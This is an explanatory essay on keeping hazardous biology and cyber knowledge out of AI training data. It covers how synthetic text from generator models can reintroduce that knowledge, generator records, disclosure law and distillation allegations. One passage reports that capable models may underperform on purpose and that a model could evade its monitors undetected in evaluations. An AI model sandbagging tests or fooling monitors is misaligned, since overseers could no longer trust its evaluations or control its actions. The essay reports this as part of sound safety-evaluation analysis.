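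The labeller probably does need the knowledge. In Rathi and Radford's tests, their filtered models' internal activity distinguished medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model's did, and the gap closed as the models grew. But the filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A hazard screen has to make similarly fine distinctions, such as between routine virology and the part that could help someone build a weapon. A filtered labeller could discard everything that looked unfamiliar, but that would also remove a lot of useful biology.

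Finding a good enough labeller may get harder. Rathi and Radford's labels came from models far more capable than the ones they were training, but a company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to label its data. Labelling individual tokens may help. When Rathi and Radford trained a classifier on labels from a much weaker classifier, it outperformed the weaker one at labelling tokens but not at labelling whole documents.

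Unlearning also needs a model that knows the hazardous material. Lee and colleagues had Google's Gemini Flash turn WMDP's hazardous and harmless collections into questions and answers. The original collections differed in so many ways that the researchers suspect a model could tell them apart without learning which knowledge to drop. A developer that copies this step has to keep the hazardous questions and answers out of every later training mix, or it will train on hazardous text that it had produced itself.

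### One filtered base, two models

These roles fit O'Brien's proposal of a filtered model for the public and a fuller copy for registered biologists. Roland and colleagues tested a version of this, which they call model branching. They trained a base model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens, then fine-tuned separate copies on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics or the programming language Lisp. The fine-tuning data for each copy combined about 40 million tokens on its subject with some of the original data.

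The copies scored about the same as models trained from scratch with one subject left in and the others filtered out, both on the subject each copy had studied and on the ones it lacked. Training five models from scratch took five times as much computing as one ordinary run, while branching took no more than one run. So specialist models need not perform much worse if a developer filters first and teaches the subject later, at least for models of this size and subjects this small.

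The company still has to run several models. It can save memory by keeping one base model with a small add-on for each subject, but Roland and colleagues found that these add-ons generally worked less well when more than one was switched on. Their own switchable modules didn't have this problem.

Neither arrangement prevents reintroduction. In O'Brien's plan, both branches go through ordinary post-training, where much of the data may come from an unfiltered chatbot. The public branch could then learn knowledge that only the other branch was supposed to have. Roland and colleagues did not test post-training. Branching also carries over the filter's mistakes. When half the labels were missing, the branched models kept as much of the unwanted ability as the filtered ones did. Any hazardous knowledge that the base model learned by mistake would also end up in every copy.

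The developer also has to control which branch generates training text for the other. The public branch can safely generate text for the restricted one, but text from the restricted branch would carry the restricted knowledge back into the public one. The restricted branch would make a good labeller of training data for the next public model, since it has the restricted knowledge and would only have to mark text for deletion.

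The more the dangerous and useful parts of a subject overlap, the more science the public branch loses. A medical student using the public branch might get worse answers about viruses, and a small laboratory might find registration too much trouble. Registered users could also publish the restricted branch's answers, and the next developer to crawl the web would collect them.

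## What must a safety claim based on filtering say about generators?

OpenAI made one of the more specific public statements about pretraining filtering when it released the weights of GPT-OSS in August 2025. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it says it removed harmful content, especially on biosecurity, "by reusing the CBRN pre-training filters from GPT-4o". CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. For post-training, OpenAI mentions reinforcement learning on problems from coding, mathematics, science and other fields. It doesn't say whether other models wrote any of those problems or any of the pretraining text.

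GPT-4o and GPT-OSS used the same filters, so if GPT-4o wrote some of GPT-OSS's training data, the generator was at least partly filtered. But the filters would have missed the same types of document for both models. GPT-4o could have learned hazardous knowledge from those documents and restated it in plainer words in the data it wrote for GPT-OSS.

### What developers state in 2026

More recent statements from the largest companies are vaguer. OpenAI writes in the data section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it filtered the data through its usual pipeline, "including to reduce personal information", but it mentions no biology or cyber filter there. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person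 guiding each step. OpenAI's main protections are training against jailbreaks, monitoring, and tighter security around the model. These are ways to control a model that has the skill, and OpenAI doesn't claim that Astra lacks it.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a separate document for the European Union, lists some of Astra's generators, including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the reasoning version of GPT-5.4 as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, the level below Critical. A developer that wanted to keep hacking knowledge out of a new model would have good reason to check what such a generator wrote.

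OpenAI also used unnamed internal and third-party models, partly to add data in domains where specialised training data is scarce. This is a sensible use of synthetic data, but filtering makes some biology data scarce, so a process that fills gaps in the training data could direct generators towards the material the filter removed. OpenAI doesn't report whether it guards against this.

Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) summarises Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which were released in September and October 2026. All three trained partly on "synthetic data generated by other models", but Anthropic doesn't name those models. It describes its data filtering as "deduplication and classification" without saying what the classifiers looked for. Anthropic treats all three as able to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon.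 Its safeguards include automated filters that block such requests during use. This fits Wei's account of why the company preferred to monitor conversations.

Developers can disclose more than this. The K2-Horizon team and NVIDIA both name generators and give figures for how much text some of them produced. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards in general.

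### What a filtering claim can mean

If a company says it filtered hazardous biology out of its training data, a reader might take this to mean that the web corpus was filtered, that the released model lacks the knowledge, or that an attacker would struggle to teach it. Any of these can be true without the others. A model trained on a filtered corpus can learn the missing facts from synthetic data. A small model may know little virology even if nobody filtered anything, and a model put through unlearning can fail a quiz on the material yet relearn it quickly.

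| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer filtered the corpus | which datasets the filter covered, how much it removed, and its error rates on each kind of text | whether other data returned the knowledge |
| The released model lacks the knowledge | tests after all training, with refusals removed, compared with a matching unfiltered model | whether fine-tuning would restore it |
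| The model resists relearning | fine-tuning with a stated amount of text and several learning rates, compared with a matching unfiltered model | what better text or a larger budget would do |

Published experiments support these claims only for the models that the researchers tested. Chen and colleagues showed that filtering reduced what a newly pretrained model knew, but this is little evidence about a Claude model that has since trained on other models' output. O'Brien and colleagues ran their relearning tests on models whose midtraining data was also filtered and which had no post-training. A developer that has not screened its later data as thoroughly needs to run the test on its own model rather than cite their result.

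OpenAI tested the finished GPT-OSS model, and tested it again after the worst-case fine-tuning described earlier. These tests are much better evidence about the released model than a description of the filter. But they checked whether the model reached OpenAI's High threshold and whether it went far beyond other open models. A model can do neither and still know a good deal of what the filter was supposed to remove.

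### A record for each generator

To extend a filtering claim to all of its training data, a developer needs to account for the models that wrote some of it. A useful record would have six entries for each generator:

- Its identity, including the exact version, and whether the student learned from its text or its probabilities.
- Its own filtering, including which models wrote its training data. If the developer can't find this out, it should enter "unknown" and treat the generator as unfiltered.
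- The prompts, with a random sample, and whether they supplied source documents.
- The volume of text that went into training, by stage, counting repeats.
- The screening, with its measured recall on that generator's output in that format.
- The estimated residue, meaning the text on the removed subject that is still there after screening.

A rough estimate of the residue is

R = V × h × (1 − c)

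where V is the number of tokens the generator produced, h is the share on the removed subject, and c is the share of that text the screen catches. The weak point is c. To measure it, the developer needs to know about hazardous passages that the screen missed, and those are the ones it hasn't found.

A more direct method is to have experts read a random sample of what passed the screen. If they read n documents and find nothing on the removed subject, the true share of documents on that subject is probably below 3/n, at 95% confidence. Reading 3,000 documents without finding any would put the limit at 0.1%. If the generator wrote 20 billion tokens in documents of similar length, up to 20 million tokens could still be on the subject. To lower that limit to 1 million, experts would have to read 60,000 documents and find none on the subject.

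The developer could save effort by reading more of the documents that its classifier scored just below the threshold, where most of the misses probably are. It would still need to sample some of the rest at random, because the classifier may give a very low score to a plainly worded lesson.

Better tools may help show which parts of the residue had any effect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes research on methods that attribute a model's behaviour to particular training examples, partly so that developers can choose safer pretraining data. A developer who used such a method to trace a worrying answer to a generated lesson could look up the generator and check its other lessons on the subject, but only if the developer had kept the text and labelled it by generator.

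### The record for an invented model

Suppose a company wants to release an open-weight model that it trained on 8 trillion tokens of filtered web text and about 2 trillion tokens of synthetic data from four sources. It has sampled each source to estimate how much of the text is about the subject that was filtered out.

| Generator | Its own filtering | Prompts | Tokens produced | On the removed subject | Screen catches | Residue |
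|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the company's own small model | same filter as the student | rewrite a filtered web page | 2 trillion | 20 million | 90% | 2 million |
| an open-weight chat model | unknown | write a science lesson from memory | 40 billion | 80 million | 95% | 4 million |
| a commercial reasoning model | "filtered for safety", no details | solve exam problems step by step | 5 billion | 25 million | 60% | 10 million |
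| unknown models, in a downloaded chat dataset | unknown | unknown | 3 billion | 3 million | not screened | 3 million |

Over half of the 19 million tokens of residue come from the reasoning model, which wrote only about 0.25% of the synthetic text. A company that divided its effort in proportion to volume would have spent nearly all of it on the rewritten web pages.

The residue from the rewritten pages is probably also the least worrying, because most of it restates pages that had already passed the filter.

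Judging from the record, the company could make some easy improvements. If a better classifier caught 90% of the relevant text in the reasoning traces, the amount left after filtering would fall from 10 million tokens to 2.5 million. The company could also screen the downloaded dataset, even without knowing who wrote it, or drop the dataset altogether.

The company could truthfully say that it filtered its web corpus, screened three of its four synthetic sources, and estimates that 19 million tokens on the subject remain in the synthetic data. It could not claim on this basis that the model lacks the knowledge, because only testing the model could show that.

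### Why not just test the final model?

A developer might reply that recording generators takes a lot of work for little benefit, because what matters is what the released model can do. A test of that model reflects knowledge from every source, including documents the filter missed and generators nobody recorded. Records can also be wrong or falsified.

Much of this reply is right, and a developer with time for only one of the two should test the model. But it relies on tests being able to show that knowledge is absent, which is harder than showing that it is present.

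A model that refuses dangerous questions will score badly whatever it has learned, so testers have to remove its refusals and try a range of prompts. Capable models may also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it found that the model could do this in evaluations without being detected. These were adversarial tests, and OpenAI found Astra better behaved overall than the model before it. Still, a low score from a model like Astra is weaker evidence of ignorance than a low score from the small models in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments.

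Proxy benchmarks can fail to detect knowledge, as well as overstate it when a model guesses well. A model may have a poor grasp of virology in general but have learned one procedure well because its training data included dozens of lessons on it written by a generator. A quiz on general prerequisites would probably not detect that knowledge.

A test covers only a sample of what the filter removed, so a model that fails every question may still know some of the rest. Suppose the filter removed 20,000 distinct facts, and the developer tests 300 of them at random and finds that the model knows none. By the same 3/n rule, the model might still know up to 1% of them, or 200 facts. With the record, testers can also ask about facts in the text that got past the screen, instead of relying on a random sample to include them.

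The record also helps when a model fails a test. If the invented company's model answered too many virology questions correctly, the company would have a list of four possible causes, with an estimate for each. Without a record, it might have to retrain the model several times to find the cause.

Finally, an ordinary test covers only the weights as released, and people change them after release. Relearning tests partly address this, and they can also detect effects that a quiz misses. Suppose a filtered model needs 200 million tokens of fine-tuning to reach a certain score before it is trained on synthetic data, but only 120 million afterwards. Its quiz score without fine-tuning may be unchanged, but the synthetic data has cut the amount of text an attacker needs by 40%. To detect this, the developer has to keep a copy of the model from before the synthetic data was added.

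A relearning test covers only the text and budget that the testers used, so the developer should state both. Many people who fine-tune an open model for ordinary purposes use text from an unfiltered chatbot, which the original developer's record can't cover. The developer's safety claim should therefore specify the version of the weights it applies to, and anyone who trains the model further needs to add their own generators to the record.

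### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, using an official template. In its summary for Astra, OpenAI had to state whether it, or someone acting for it, had created synthetic data to train the model, and what kinds of media the data included. It also had to name the general-purpose models that generated the data if they were on the market, and give information about any others. It met the last requirement with a general description, "specialized internal and third-party models".

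This covers part of the first entry in a generator record and very little of the rest. The synthetic data section has no question on how the generators' own training data was filtered, what prompts were used, or how much text each generator produced. Providers give the total amount of training text only in broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A separate question covers the removal of illegal content, but hazardous text, such as a virology paper, can be legal.

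The wording also leaves a gap for synthetic data that other people made. A provider that downloads a public dataset written by chatbots could list it as a publicly available dataset, since nobody created it on the provider's behalf. Providers have to name only the large datasets in that category, and OpenAI named just Common Crawl. The invented company's downloaded chat dataset might not appear under synthetic data, and neither would the model-written web pages that OpenAI's crawler collected up to May 2026.

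The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed. The Code's documentation form covers the models and methods a provider used to generate synthetic data. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request this information, but the provider doesn't have to publish it. The Code mentions filtering training data as one possible safety measure, but signatories can choose others.

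California's training-data law, AB 2013, passed in 2024 and took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the datasets behind a generative AI system, including whether they used synthetic data. Developers may explain what the synthetic data was for, but the law doesn't require them to do so or to name the generator.

A developer could therefore satisfy the public disclosure rules in both places while training a filtered model on millions of unscreened biology lessons. This is unsurprising, since much of the pressure for these rules came from concerns about copyright and personal data. The EU form could probably cover hazardous knowledge with a few more questions, such as whether the provider applied its safety filters to synthetic data.

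### Generators that nobody declares

Disclosure rules also depend on developers being willing to name their generators, and some may have strong reasons not to. In a joint cybersecurity advisory on large-scale distillation, issued on 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of secretly training on American models.

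The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly broke the American developers' terms of use and hid their activity by going through resellers and a grey market of proxies. The agencies also allege that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic had made a similar accusation in February. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported that Anthropic had counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

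None of the six companies immediately responded to requests for comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson who urged the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own technological strength. The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. It also described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies use too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

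The ministry had made the same two arguments in July, after earlier accusations about Kimi K3. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries. Both arguments can be true, but the second doesn't help establish which models were used to train Kimi K3.

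The advisory isn't a reliable record of generators either, because its dates are inconsistent as written. NSA, CISA and FBI state that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or a longer period.

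The advisory also isn't evidence that hazardous knowledge was transferred. The skills it lists for DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba include software engineering, mathematics, legal work, creative writing and customer service, but not biology or chemistry. Some of the alleged generators had also been trained on filtered data. The agencies include GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-OSS model among Moonshot's sources, and OpenAI used the same CBRN filters for both.

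If the allegations are broadly right, though, developers who did nothing wrong also have a problem. Many developers use open Chinese models as generators. A developer who used a recent Kimi model could accurately record the model's name, version and prompts without knowing that some of its knowledge came from Claude. The safest response is to treat the model as unfiltered, like any generator with an unknown history, and screen all its output.

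A company that secretly distils another's model may not know exactly what it is training on. The agencies advise American developers to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, to make the text less useful. A company that buys access through a reseller might also struggle to confirm which model answered. So even a private, honest record could list the wrong generator, or describe text that the generator's developer had altered.

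Outsiders have few ways to fill in an entry that a developer leaves out. The company that runs the generator can look for suspicious patterns in its logs, such as new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits. Such patterns show that someone collected a lot of text, but not whether it went into a particular model. Developers also often delete passages in which a generator gives its own name, so that their model doesn't introduce itself as someone else's, and this removes some of the easiest evidence of where the text came from.

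### Who could check a record

If a developer publishes its training data, anyone can check the record. This is the most open arrangement, but it also releases any hazardous text that filtering missed, so it suits developers whose remaining text is harmless or who have screened it very thoroughly.

Most large developers keep their data private, so someone with inside access has to do the checking. The company behind a commercial generator could confirm how much text a customer bought and perhaps provide a sample of the prompts, but it couldn't confirm what the customer did with the text. The EU's AI Office can request documents from providers, but those documents are only as reliable as the providers' own records.

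Evaluators who work inside a company are better placed to check a generator record. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper by Charnock, Williams and colleagues listed by GovAI, argues that embedding evaluators can allow deeper assessment of risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices. Reintroduction is one such risk, because the prompts, logs and training text are all internal. The evaluators could check the record only if the company let them see all three.

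An embedded evaluator could start by comparing the invented company's data record with its training logs. The record covers 8 trillion tokens of web text and 2.048 trillion of synthetic data, or 10.048 trillion in total. If the logs show that the model processed 10.1 trillion tokens, and the company used each document once, then the record is missing 52 billion tokens, which is more than all of the science lessons contain.

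The evaluator could then draw its own random sample from the stored training data, so that the company doesn't choose what the evaluator sees. It could compare the generator labels in the sample with the logs of the jobs that produced the text, and send some of the recorded prompts to the same generator to see whether similar text comes back. Estimating the residue would also require biologists, so evaluators who specialise in AI may have to bring them in.

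The evaluator could publish the share of synthetic text that came from identified generators, the screen's recall on each format, and the upper limit on the residue, while leaving out the generators' names and every example. The company might object to publishing more, because its choice of generators and prompts is commercially valuable, and some of the residue would be unsafe to print.
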